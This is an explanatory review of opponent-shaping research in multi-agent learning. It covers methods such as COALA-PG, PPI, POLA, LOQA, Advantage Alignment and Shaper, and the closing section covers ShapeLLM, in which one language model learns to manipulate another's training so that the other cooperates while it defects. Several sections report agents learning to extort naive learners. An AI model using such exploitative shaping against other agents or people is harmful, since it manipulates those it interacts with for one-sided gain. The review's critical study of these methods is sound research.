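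This game has no single "cooperate" move, so the shapers had to influence longer patterns of behaviour. The naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so each began as a copy of one of the current shapers and then updated naively. LOLA similarly starts its simulated learner from another shaper's parameters. The experiment leaves open whether less capable naive learners would have the same effect.

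### How secure is the explanation?

Meulemans and colleagues prove that COALA-PG gives the correct gradient on average for shaping naive learners. They also prove that it estimates a LOLA-like gradient if the shaper remembers only the current episode and the naive learners start from the other shapers' parameters. This gradient includes rewards from the learner's whole training, while LOLA's includes only those after the last simulated update.

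The claims that shapers will learn to extort, that two extorters will start to cooperate, and that a mixed pool will reach cooperation rest on simulations, since neither proof establishes them. The simulations with exact gradients support each other well because they change one part of the mechanism at a time and produce the expected result.

Independent evidence for the neural-network version is weaker. No code is available for COALA-PG, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Their version passed their test for shaping naive learners but didn't reproduce cooperation in the mixed pool. It scored 0.035 on their measure of how much of the published effect they recovered, below the 0.5 they required. Using the original number of optimiser steps didn't help. The rebuild may contain a mistake, but nobody outside the original team has confirmed that COALA-PG leads to cooperation in mixed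 pools.

Lee and colleagues also trained agents to cooperate without using naive learners. Their method, DUOS, learns an update rule instead of a policy, and a version trained only in self-play reached full cooperation in the IPD. But this training rewarded each copy with the average of both copies' returns. Each copy therefore received half of its partner's gain and had a direct reason to cooperate, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that selfish shapers need naive learners.

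The mechanism may also depend on the game. In the IPD, the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate, and when both agents move towards that reply, both do better. In Chicken, the best reply to a player who always goes straight is to swerve. If only one of two aggressive shapers learns to swerve, the other has no reason to change, and the outcome is unequal instead of cooperative. M-FOS pairs did learn to swerve after Lu and colleagues' schedule, so an equal outcome is possible. However, Meulemans and colleagues tested their explanation only in the IPD and CleanUp-lite.

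Naive learners matter most for escaping defection. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents still cooperated after the schedule had removed all naive learners, so cooperation can last for some time without them, but it may not be secure. Two agents that always cooperate rarely use their responses to defection, so the plain gradient does little to preserve those responses. If random changes made the agents too forgiving, the gradient would favour defection again. Naive learners help prevent this, because a shaper that stops punishing defection soon earns less from them.

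This mechanism requires a steady supply of naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues trained each naive learner for one meta-episode, then replaced it with a fresh one. If selection removed the exploited learners, the population would lose this source of pressure. The naive learner doesn't have to be a separate agent, though. Weis and colleagues report a similar path to cooperation among agents that adapt to each other within an episode, which makes each of them open to extortion.

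## Can shaping arise without being built in?

LOLA simulates the other agent's update, while M-FOS and COALA-PG train over meta-episodes in which the other agent learns. Weis and colleagues trained neural networks with fairly ordinary reinforcement learning, using neither method. Each agent tried to raise only its own return, yet the agents learned to shape each other and then to cooperate.

The game is an iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. A learner plays another learner in half of its episodes and a fixed memory-one policy in the other half. The fixed policy's five probabilities of cooperating are random numbers between 0 and 1. The learner isn't told which kind of opponent it has, so it has to work this out from the moves it sees.

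### Learning within an episode

The best way to play against a random policy depends on the policy. Among policies that respond only to the other player's last move, about 1 in 8 reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and defecting is better against the rest. A learner therefore gets more reward if it can find out which kind it is playing against.

A learner may need only a few rounds to identify its opponent. Suppose the opponent is either a reciprocator, which repeats the learner's last move 90% of the time, or a coin-tosser. If five responses in a row match the learner's moves, a reciprocator was (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19 times, as likely to produce them as a coin-tosser. The learner can then cooperate for the rest of the game.

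A recurrent network can make this kind of inference in its memory without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Over one episode, its play changes much as a naive learner's does over many updates, because it moves towards whatever earns the most reward against the opponent's apparent policy. It also tends to treat that policy as fixed, which is correct for the random opponents it faces in training.

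Other agents can shape an agent that adapts within an episode, and they can learn to do so with an ordinary policy gradient. Suppose agent 1 rewards cooperation in round 10, and agent 2 responds by cooperating more from round 20 onwards. Agent 1 benefits in the same episode, so its policy gradient credits the earlier move. If agent 2 updated only between episodes, the benefit would come too late to count in agent 1's return for that episode, which is why M-FOS and COALA-PG need meta-episodes.

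Weis and colleagues describe each agent as a naive learner within an episode and a learning-aware agent across its weight updates. Through these updates, it learns to influence how its opponent adapts during a game. The updates do not account for the opponent's next weight update, so both agents are still naive about each other's weight updates, which is the original sense of the term.

### Two training methods

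One of the two methods was independent advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that contains nothing specific to other agents. The network chooses actions and also estimates V, the return it expects from the current history onwards. After each move, the algorithm calculates

A = r + γV(next history) − V(current history),

where r is the reward and γ is 0.99. If A is positive, the move turned out better than expected, and training makes it more likely.

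The other method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), was new. A network learns to predict everything in an episode, including the agent's own actions. Write x for the history so far and p(a | x) for the predicted probability that the agent takes action a. For each action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the total reward, Q̂(x, a). It then plays

π(a | x) = p(a | x) · exp(β · Q̂(x, a)) / Z.

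Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β, which was 0.01, controls how strongly the estimated values change the prediction.

For example, suppose the network predicts cooperation with probability 0.5, and estimates a total reward of 10 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The formula multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(0.1), or about 1.1, so the agent cooperates with probability 0.525. A new network then trains on the resulting games, and its predictions become the next starting point. Weis and colleagues used 30 rounds of retraining. After that many rounds, the odds would reach about 20 to 1 if every network copied the previous policy exactly and the difference in estimated reward stayed at 10. In practice the change is slower, because each network also trains on all the earlier games.

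The formula gives the policy that maximises the estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the predicted policy, and a small β means a large penalty. The penalty is useful because the estimates come from simulated games in which the agent keeps acting as predicted, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the prediction.

PPI can learn to shape because the network also predicts how opponents respond. If opponents have tended to cooperate in return, the simulated games include that response, and Q̂ is higher for cooperating. Q̂ doesn't include effects that take longer than 15 rounds to appear.

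The PPI network first trained on 200,000 games between pairs of random memory-one policies. Each of the 30 phases then added 20,000 games.

### Removing the labels' absence and the random opponents

With both methods, learners in the mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed the training conditions in two ways. They ran each condition with 10 random seeds:

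| Training condition | Random opponents? | Opponent identified in advance? | Play between learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | Yes | No | Cooperation |
| Mixed pool with identification | Yes | Yes | Mutual defection |
| Learners only | No | No | Mutual defection |

When the pool contained only learners, they had no varied set of opponents to adapt to, and they fell into mutual defection as naive learners usually do. For PPI, this test also replaced the pretraining games between memory-one policies with random sequences of moves, so either change could explain the failure. The A2C agents also defected, and their result doesn't have this problem.

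The test with identification is more informative because it kept the random opponents. At the start of each episode, the learner received either the exact probabilities of its random opponent or a string of zeros if it was facing another learner. It could choose the best reply to a random policy without inferring anything, and could learn a separate way of playing against other learners. Games between learners then had the same problem as in the learners-only pool. Variety among opponents was not enough to produce cooperation when the agents could respond to it without in-context learning.

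However, identification gave the learner both the opponent's type and its exact policy. A learner that knew only that it was facing some random policy would still have to adapt during those games, but it could stop adapting against other learners. Testing that case would show whether cooperation depends on the ability to adapt or on not knowing when to use it.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

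Weis and colleagues also tested, step by step, whether extortion turns into cooperation here as it did with COALA-PG. For that to happen, in-context learning has to make an agent vulnerable to extortion.

A PPI agent trained only against random memory-one policies was able to find the best response to each fixed strategy it was tested against within an episode. The A2C version did the same.

Next, they froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within an episode but could no longer learn from one episode to the next. The new agent learned to make the frozen agent cooperate while taking the larger share of the reward for itself.

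The PPI extorter scored about 0.9 per round and the A2C extorter about 1.25. Mutual cooperation gives 1, and a fixed extorter facing a player that replies optimally can get at most 1.5. The PPI extorter thus outscored its opponent but earned slightly less than it would have under full mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues could not tell whether A2C had found a better way to exploit its opponent or had faced an opponent that was easier to exploit. They thought the A2C agent's irregular play over the episode suggested a complex strategy tailored to that opponent, while the PPI agent's play looked more like ordinary extortion.

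Finally, they trained two copies of the extorting agents against each other. Within an episode, each PPI agent's pressure made the other cooperate more as the rounds went on. The weight updates then reinforced this, so later episodes were more cooperative too. In the exact-gradient experiments behind COALA-PG, agents could become more cooperative only across episodes, through weight updates.

The last step was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, its extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The absence of random opponents from this test may also have contributed. In the mixed pool, random opponents give agents a continuing reason to adapt to their opponents, and the A2C learners there did end up cooperating.

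Episodes from early in mixed-pool training show the same sequence, with learners trying to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperating more later in the episode. When they recognised a random opponent that didn't reciprocate much, they mostly defected. These episodes link the separate tests to what happened in the full pool.

### How far does cooperation "emerge"?

Weis and colleagues write that the cooperative mechanism "emerges naturally in this setting". This is a fair description of the shaping. The agents learned to extort because it raised their own return. Nobody gave them a model of their opponent's learning rule, divided them into shapers and naive learners, or rewarded them for influencing each other.

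That description fits the cooperation less well, because the cooperation depended on a pool that the researchers had designed. The same algorithms produced defection when the pool had no random policies. These policies in effect replace the naive learners of COALA-PG. They are easier to supply because they don't have to learn, but someone still has to put them in the pool and keep them there.

The kind of variety should matter too. If the mechanism is right, a pool of many different policies that all fail to reciprocate would not produce cooperation, because defecting is the best reply to all of them and an agent would gain nothing by telling them apart. Drawing probabilities uniformly at random produces some policies that reward cooperation and many that don't. Weis and colleagues used only this distribution and an equal split between random opponents and learners, so it is unclear how far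 either could change before cooperation failed.

The length of the game also matters because if both players know which round is last, each does better by defecting in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game for networks as small as theirs. A more capable network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

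Pretraining is a smaller concern. It gave the PPI network experience of memory-one opponents before it played against another learner, but A2C reached cooperation in the mixed pool without it. However, Weis and colleagues tuned A2C separately for each experiment and reported the best-performing settings, so the results may depend on tuning.

Cooperation alone does not prove shaping, because the gradient learners that Wolfe and Plotkin simulated could also come close to full cooperation without trying to influence one another's learning. The case for shaping therefore depends on the test against the frozen agent, which shows an agent learning to exploit another's adaptation.

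The evidence for this route to cooperation comes from closely connected teams. Three of the seven researchers on these experiments also worked on COALA-PG. An independent reimplementation of COALA-PG did not reproduce cooperation in its mixed pool. The new experiments use simpler training methods, so they should be easier to replicate.

### Agents that predict themselves

The idea for PPI came from a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these embedded agents with the usual kind, which have beliefs about their environment but treat their own choices as separate from it.

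An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes". Each universe λ describes how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does, including other agents. The agent gives each one a weight w(λ) and makes its predictions from the weighted mixture

ρ = Σ w(λ) · λ.

The agent updates the weights it gives to possible universes after its own actions as well as after its observations. If it thinks the other player may be a copy of itself, then after cooperating it gives more weight to universes in which both players cooperate, so it expects more cooperation from the other player.

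The agent uses this link to decide what to do, so it follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. When two players move at the same time, neither move can affect the other, so a causal reasoner defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy of itself.

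A *subjective embedded equilibrium* is a set of policies and beliefs that meets two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what others would do if it acted differently.
- Each agent's beliefs correctly predict the play that actually occurs.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies, which stay fixed when that player considers changing its own. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, an agent may believe that the others' actions would change along with its own. If no agent holds such beliefs, play in repeated games is the same as in some Nash equilibrium.

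Suppose two agents play a single round with the payoffs above, and each believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε. Each agent then expects 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates. As ε approaches zero, the belief approaches what actually happens, and mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the single round.

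Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium of this kind, so the concept allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which the agents' initial beliefs decide the outcome. Two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and otherwise thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same range of possible policies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this range would have defected in every round so far.

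If both have always defected, the probability of that history is m for a pair of copies and m² for two independent players. The odds that the other player is a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m. Cooperating gains 1 if it is a copy and loses 1 if it isn't, so the agent should cooperate once

α > m / (1 + m).

The agents defect at first because m starts at 1, and m falls as continued defection rules out more policies. With α at 0.1, both agents start cooperating and never stop if m drops below 1/9, but they defect forever if it levels off above that.

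Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler. Its description is only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is about which initial beliefs are reasonable, but real learning agents may not hold those beliefs.

Embedded agents provably approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games if their initial beliefs give some weight to the universe they are really in. This condition is hard to meet because that universe includes the agents themselves and their beliefs about each other. The general solution relies on an idealised oracle that can answer questions ordinary programs cannot.

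The equilibrium's predictive power is limited in more general environments, where agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring. In these environments, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, so it never makes a change and never discovers its mistake. To rule out such cases, agents must explore enough to test their beliefs about actions they don't normally take.

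The same gap affects the link between this theory and PPI. Weis and colleagues prove that if PPI agents' networks come to perfectly predict the games they play, the agents' behavior is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their proof fills in the missing beliefs by assuming the worst possible reward after any action an agent never takes. Agents that always defect could satisfy this equilibrium as easily as agents that cooperate.

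PPI might still learn a link between its own actions and its opponent's. Each network trains on games from all earlier phases, during which both learners changed together. If they cooperated more in later phases, an agent's own cooperation would suggest that a game came from a later phase, when the other player was also more likely to cooperate. The experiments don't separate this effect from ordinary reciprocity. However, the effect can't be necessary for cooperation in the mixed pool, because the A2C learners cooperated there without predicting their own actions.

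## Does shaping work in larger games and with more players?

Three of LOLA's weaknesses become more serious in games larger than the memory-one prisoner's dilemma: its dependence on how the parameters encode the policy, its noisy estimates of the cross-derivative, and its need for the other agent's parameters. A new difficulty in larger games is that a single act of cooperation can take many moves, so its effect on the other agent shows up late.

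Later methods get around most of this when there are two players. With more players, a lone shaper loses much of its influence.

### POLA: limiting the change in behaviour

A gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but parameter changes of the same size can change behaviour by very different amounts. For example, if a logistic (S-shaped) function converts a parameter into a probability, raising the parameter by 1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but moves a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996.

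POLA limits the change in behaviour instead. Agent 1 looks for the new parameters θ that maximise

V₁(θ, θ₂′) − β · D(θ₁, θ).

D measures how much the action probabilities of the old and new policies differ, averaged over situations, and β sets the size of the penalty. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 solves the same kind of problem, so θ₂′ depends on θ, and agent 1 can shape agent 2's update through its choice of θ. Zhao and colleagues show that LOLA is a rough version of this calculation that replaces the returns with linear approximations and D with the squared distance between parameters.

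This also makes opponent modelling more reliable, because any fitted model that reproduces agent 2's behaviour leads to the same ideal update.

Zhao and colleagues tested POLA in the full-history iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), where LOLA pairs had often learned to always defect. Mutual cooperation gave each player 0.33 per round and mutual defection gave 0. POLA pairs almost always cooperated, with or without a fitted model of the other agent, and they defected against a program that always defects. In the Coin Game, where two agents on a grid can take each other's coins, POLA pairs came close to the cooperative maximum of a third of a point per move. Fitted models lowered cooperation slightly. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

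POLA needs extra computation to do this. If agent 1 takes M steps per update and simulates K steps of agent 2's learning for each one, the update needs M × (K + 1) batches of simulated games. Like LOLA, POLA differentiates through agent 2's learning, so its derivatives are also noisy.

### LOQA: influencing what the other agent's actions are worth

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid simulating the other agent's updates altogether. They assume that agent 2 prefers actions with higher expected returns, in a specific way:

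p(b | s) = exp(Q₂(s, b)) / Σ exp(Q₂(s, b′)).

Here p(b | s) is the probability that agent 2 takes action b in situation s, and Q₂(s, b) is its expected return after doing so. The sum runs over all of agent 2's possible actions b′.

Agent 1 can change Q₂ because agent 2's return depends on how agent 1 responds. Suppose agent 2 expects the same return from cooperating and defecting, so it cooperates half the time. If agent 1 starts to reciprocate and this makes cooperating worth 0.4 more than defecting, the formula puts agent 2's probability of cooperating at about 0.6.

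LOQA adds this influence to the usual policy gradient. For each pair of moves in a sampled game, agent 1 follows

A₁ · ∇₁[log π₁(a | s) + log p(b | s)].

A₁ is agent 1's advantage, or how much better the round went for it than expected. If agent 2's move was good for agent 1, the second term changes agent 1's policy so that the move becomes more rewarding for agent 2. The update has no second derivative and doesn't require agent 2's parameters, but agent 1 does need agent 2's rewards to estimate Q₂. In the experiments, it also had access to agent 2's value estimates.

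LOQA agents trained against copies of themselves, including copies saved earlier in training. In a Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, a pair of LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per move, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate and about 0 for two that take every coin. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA scored −0.05 and POLA −0.03. Aghajohari and colleagues report that training took two hours for LOQA and eight for POLA on the same type of processor.

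The gap widened on larger grids, where retaliating takes more steps and an agent is less likely to discover it by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues counted a run as passing only if it scored well both against its own kind and against constant defection. All three LOQA runs passed on grids up to 6×6, and two of three did at 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than 3×3. The comparison favours LOQA somewhat, because its developers increased its batch size for these tests but kept the published settings for the other two methods. They also chose the strictest threshold knowing that LOQA scored much higher on large grids.

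LOQA's main weakness is its assumption that the other agent chooses actions according to their expected returns. If the agent chooses differently, it won't respond as LOQA predicts. The formula also requires a list of separate actions, so it can't handle a continuous choice such as how much money to invest.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's shaping term to a product of two advantages. They began by ignoring the denominator in the formula for agent 2's policy. This leaves

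β · A₁ · ∇₁Q₂(s, b),

where β sets how strongly agent 2 responds to expected returns. Agent 1 can affect Q₂ through its later moves. The ordinary policy-gradient formula expresses that effect as a sum over those moves, with each one weighted by agent 2's advantage at the time. Every earlier advantage of agent 1 therefore multiplies every later advantage of agent 2. Collecting all the terms for agent 1's move at time t gives a modified advantage:

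A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t), with the sum over all k < t.

The bracket measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, with recent rounds counting more. A standard algorithm such as PPO can use A* where it would normally use A₁. The sign of the added term depends on the two factors:

| Agent 1's past advantages | Agent 2's advantage now | Effect on agent 1's current action | Meaning |
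|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Return a benefit |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Don't harm a helpful partner |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Don't help a harmful partner |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Retaliate |

This leads to reciprocity in the IPD, for example when two agents choose their moves by tossing a coin. Cooperating lowers agent 1's payoff by 0.5 compared with tossing the coin, and raises agent 2's by 1. If agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, agent 1's advantage in that round was 1 on average. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the modified advantage of cooperating now is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.31, so agent 1 learns to cooperate. If agent 2 defected, agent 1's average advantage in that round was −1, and the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31. Agent 1 therefore learns to copy agent 2's last move, as in tit-for-tat.

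Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the parameters describe the policy, LOLA's shaping term is also made of products of the two agents' advantages. They also prove that their own added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Their method therefore won't move agents away from a good equilibrium or out of mutual defection, so it has to influence them before they settle into defecting.

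In IPD games of 16 rounds, Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, and in the Coin Game they did about as well as LOQA. The method also handles continuous actions, which Duque and colleagues tested with a negotiation game. Two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for every item, and receive

own bid × own value / max(5, sum of both bids).

Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. An agent cooperates by bidding 5 for the items it values more and 1 for the rest, and defects by bidding 5 for everything. With two items, one worth more to each agent, the formula gives each agent 4.33 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4.67 and the cooperator gets 2.67.

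PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. When trained instead on the sum of both agents' rewards, they cooperated with each other but kept cooperating with agents that exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by agents that always defected. Duque and colleagues made the agents' valuations public because their method uses the other agent's rewards, which would have given it an unfair advantage if the valuations had been private.

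The largest test in the Advantage Alignment paper was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples from six patches. Picked apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking can destroy a patch permanently. Each agent sees only the area around it, as raw pixels. In the final evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two agents that over-harvested. On a scale where random play scores 0, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best of the other methods scored 0.94.

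This is the strongest evidence that shaping can work in a visually complex game with delayed effects. However, 1.63 is the score of the best of ten trained agents. Reporting the best score follows the rules of an earlier contest, but it doesn't show how reliably training succeeds. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) later applied Advantage Alignment to language models.

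### Shaper: one memory for two timescales

The methods above need the other agent's rewards and a theory of how it chooses or learns. Shaper, like M-FOS, needs neither, because it trains against many fresh learners. Khan and colleagues distinguish two things such an agent must remember. *History* is what has happened in the current episode, which the agent needs to reward or punish recent moves. *Context* is what happened across earlier episodes, which shows how the other agent is learning.

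M-FOS uses two networks, one that plays the game and one that adjusts the first between episodes. Shaper uses a single recurrent network for both tasks, which makes it simpler to train because the agent only has to choose moves, not settings for another network as well.

Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered networks and move towards the ones that scored best. The method needs only the total score from a meta-episode, so a long delay between shaping and its benefit disrupts training less than it would with a policy gradient.

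They tested Shaper in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with a limited view pick up "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then fire a beam at each other to interact. An agent holding one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with probability 25%. Agents that collect coins faster can interact more often, so there is no fixed score for full cooperation. Two naive learners, which mostly defected, got 5.56 each per episode. The other rows show each agent's score with a naive learner, averaged over 100 seeds:

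| Agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |

All the shapers helped the naive learner as well as themselves. In the plain IPD, by contrast, Shaper drove the naive learner's score far below the score for mutual defection. Switching the optimiser to evolution strategies doubled M-FOS's score.

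Shaper got its result partly by controlling what the learner could do. In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up almost every coin, especially the defect coins. This left the learner with cooperate coins, which earned it some reward and which it came to prefer.

Khan and colleagues also paired the trained shapers with each other, without further training. Two Shapers got 16.48 each and two M-FOS agents got 16.25, but when Shaper was paired with M-FOS, Shaper got only 7.32 and M-FOS only 5.08. Two Good Shepherds got 0. Training against naive learners therefore doesn't reliably prepare a shaper for other shapers, even in a game where shaping benefits both sides.

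### What is wrong with the Coin Game?

The same experiments exposed two problems with the Coin Game, which many researchers had used to show that shaping works beyond matrix games.

A shaper can get a high score through skill alone, without shaping its opponent. By the end of its training, it is an expert at moving around the grid, while each new naive learner is a beginner. Khan and colleagues found that the shaper could take every coin before the naive learner reached it, which left the learner with no reward to learn from. Giving each agent a view centred on its own position helped naive learners to learn. Khan and colleagues also recommend checking that a new learner can make progress against an expert that doesn't shape.

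The other problem is that the current position often reveals past moves. If both agents are on the same square as a coin, they have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one of them was taking the other's colour. An agent can punish this without memory. Good Shepherd, which has none, scored 5.44 per episode against a naive learner that scored −4.17. Shaper scored 4.63 against a naive learner that scored −3.35. If both players take coins regardless of colour, each has an expected score of 0.

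These findings cast most doubt on the early M-FOS results in the Coin Game, where Lu and colleagues trained a shaper against fresh naive learners and didn't analyse its strategy closely. LOLA's original scores in the game were already unreliable because of bugs.

The skill problem affects POLA, LOQA and Advantage Alignment less, because their main tests pair agents that can all collect coins. Those agents also defected against constant defectors, which beginners' lack of skill can't explain. But their success in the Coin Game is weak evidence that they could reciprocate in a game where past moves leave no visible trace. Commons Harvest and the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma test that better.

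### Adding more players

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended LOLA and Shaper to groups of three, four and five. They used four games, each with 100 rounds per episode:

- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, defecting pays a player 1 more than cooperating, and every other player who cooperates adds 2. Full cooperation gives each player 3 more than mutual defection in a group of three, and 7 more in a group of five.
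- In *Snowdrift*, one player is enough to clear a road for everyone, and those who help share the cost.
- In the *tragedy of the commons*, everyone gets 5 if enough players pay a cost of 3. Full cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0.
- In the *stag hunt*, hunters pay 3 each. If at least half the group hunts, every player receives 6 times the fraction who hunted. Full cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives 0.

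When a single shaper played with a group of naive learners, total welfare in most of the games was higher than with naive learners alone. Shaper usually did better than LOLA. In groups of three, Shaper always got more than its co-players.

Souly and colleagues state in their summary that shaping leads to higher welfare than naive learning, but they report that both shaping methods stop finding better outcomes than the naive baseline as they add players. The positive result therefore applies mainly to the smaller groups, and it is based on five seeds per setting.

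One shaper has less influence on each player as the group grows, as a calculation for the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of other players who cooperated in the last round. With one other player, cooperating lowers that player's payoff by 1, and the shaper's response raises it by 2. With two others, each can change the shaper's probability by only one half, so the response adds 1 and the player breaks even. With four others, it adds only 0.5, and the naive gradient points towards defection.

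The shaper could be stricter and cooperate only if everyone else did. But then a learner's move matters only when all the other learners cooperate. In a group of five where the learners choose by coin toss, that happens one time in eight, so cooperation brings back just 0.25.

The underlying problem is that the shaper must answer several players with a single move. Cooperating rewards all of them and defecting punishes all of them, regardless of what each one did. Games that let players reward or punish one another individually wouldn't have this limit, but Souly and colleagues didn't test any.

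The share of players who must cooperate matters as well as group size. In the tragedy of the commons, at least three players had to cooperate in groups of both four and five. If everyone chooses at random, that happens 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so learners in the larger group are more likely to reach the good outcome by chance.

Adding shapers helped only in some games. Souly and colleagues trained the shapers in each group together, against naive learners. In Snowdrift, more shapers raised welfare because they coordinated on which naive learner would do the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. Once shapers were the majority, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that total welfare fell. In the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, two shapers in a group of three coordinated, with one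 cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed to coordinate.

### Climate investment

Advantage Alignment handles large groups differently, because every agent uses it. Agent i adds up the other agents' current advantages and multiplies the total by its own past advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied this to InvestESG, an existing simulation of companies and investors under climate risk.

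The standard version has five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, investors choose which companies to fund, and companies decide what share of their capital to spend on reducing climate change. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought can each destroy part of a company's capital. The probability of each event in year t is

P = μt / (1 + λU) + P₀,

where U is all the money that companies have spent on mitigation so far, λ is how effective that money is, and P₀ is the starting risk. A company pays for its own mitigation, but all companies benefit from the lower risk.

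This creates a social dilemma only if λ is in a middle range. Suppose each dollar of mitigation saves every company 50 cents. The company that spends it loses 50 cents overall, while the five companies together save $2.50. Mitigation wouldn't be worthwhile even for the group if it were much less effective, and selfish companies would pay for it anyway if it were much more effective. Duque and colleagues proved that this range exists in a simplified version of the simulation.

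The original settings were outside that range. PPO agents reached about the same total wealth even when investors had an overwhelming incentive to favour green companies. Duque and colleagues therefore tried several values for the effectiveness of mitigation and chose the one where incentives made the clearest difference, which was 70 times the original.

With this change, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, including those with green incentives, and the wealth was more evenly spread. They also spent the least on mitigation, yet final climate risk was just as low, at the simulation's minimum of 0.48. They spent mainly when risk was rising and shared the cost between companies, while PPO agents spent erratically. PPO agents trained on everyone's combined reward did well with up to two companies and two investors but failed in larger groups, whereas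 Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten agents.

This is better described as improved coordination than as reduced free-riding. In the dilemma that Duque and colleagues describe, selfish companies would spend too little on mitigation, but the PPO agents spent too much. Because the simulation makes mitigation 70 times as effective as its creators had estimated, the results are weak evidence about real climate policy.

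It is also unclear how much of the gain came from shaping. The companies trained by Advantage Alignment shared one set of parameters, and so did the investors, while the PPO agents each had their own. Sharing parameters helped Advantage Alignment and hurt PPO, so Duque and colleagues compared the best version of each method.

They also identify a bias towards cooperation in the method. Early in training, agents improve faster than their estimates of future reward adjust, so most rounds turn out better than expected and past advantages are positive on average. The formula then gives each agent credit for the others' gains, as if it were training on a shared reward. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents out of mutual defection.

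## Can language-model agents shape each other's training?

Shaper tracks another agent's learning through the memory of a recurrent network. Most language models have no such memory between moves and work only from the prompt, the text they receive. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, introduces ShapeLLM, a method that writes the memory into the prompt. With ShapeLLM, one small language model got another to cooperate in almost every round while it defected in almost every round itself.

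### How ShapeLLM works

Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each move is a single token, the unit of text a language model produces, such as "C" or "D". A player that produces any other token receives a penalty. The scores exclude those rounds, which were at most a few per cent of the total.

Both models train with PPO, and the training changes only a small set of weights added to each model. The naive model's prompt describes the game and gives the moves of the last round. The naive model updates after every 20-round episode. It plays five games in parallel, so each update uses 100 moves.

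The shaper updates only after a trial of five episodes. Each trial is therefore a meta-episode, and the shaper's return covers all of it. The shaper's prompt includes a count of how many rounds have ended in each outcome, such as mutual cooperation, since the trial began. From these counts, the shaper can detect changes in the other model without access to its weights.

### Scores in five games

Each game has its own payoffs, given per round. After training, each pair played 100 more games:

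| Game | Payoffs | Two naive models | Shaper | Naive model facing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | Both cooperate 3, both defect 1, lone defector 4, lone cooperator 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | Winner 1, loser −1 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | Both swerve 2, both go straight −5, one goes straight 3 and the other swerves 1 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
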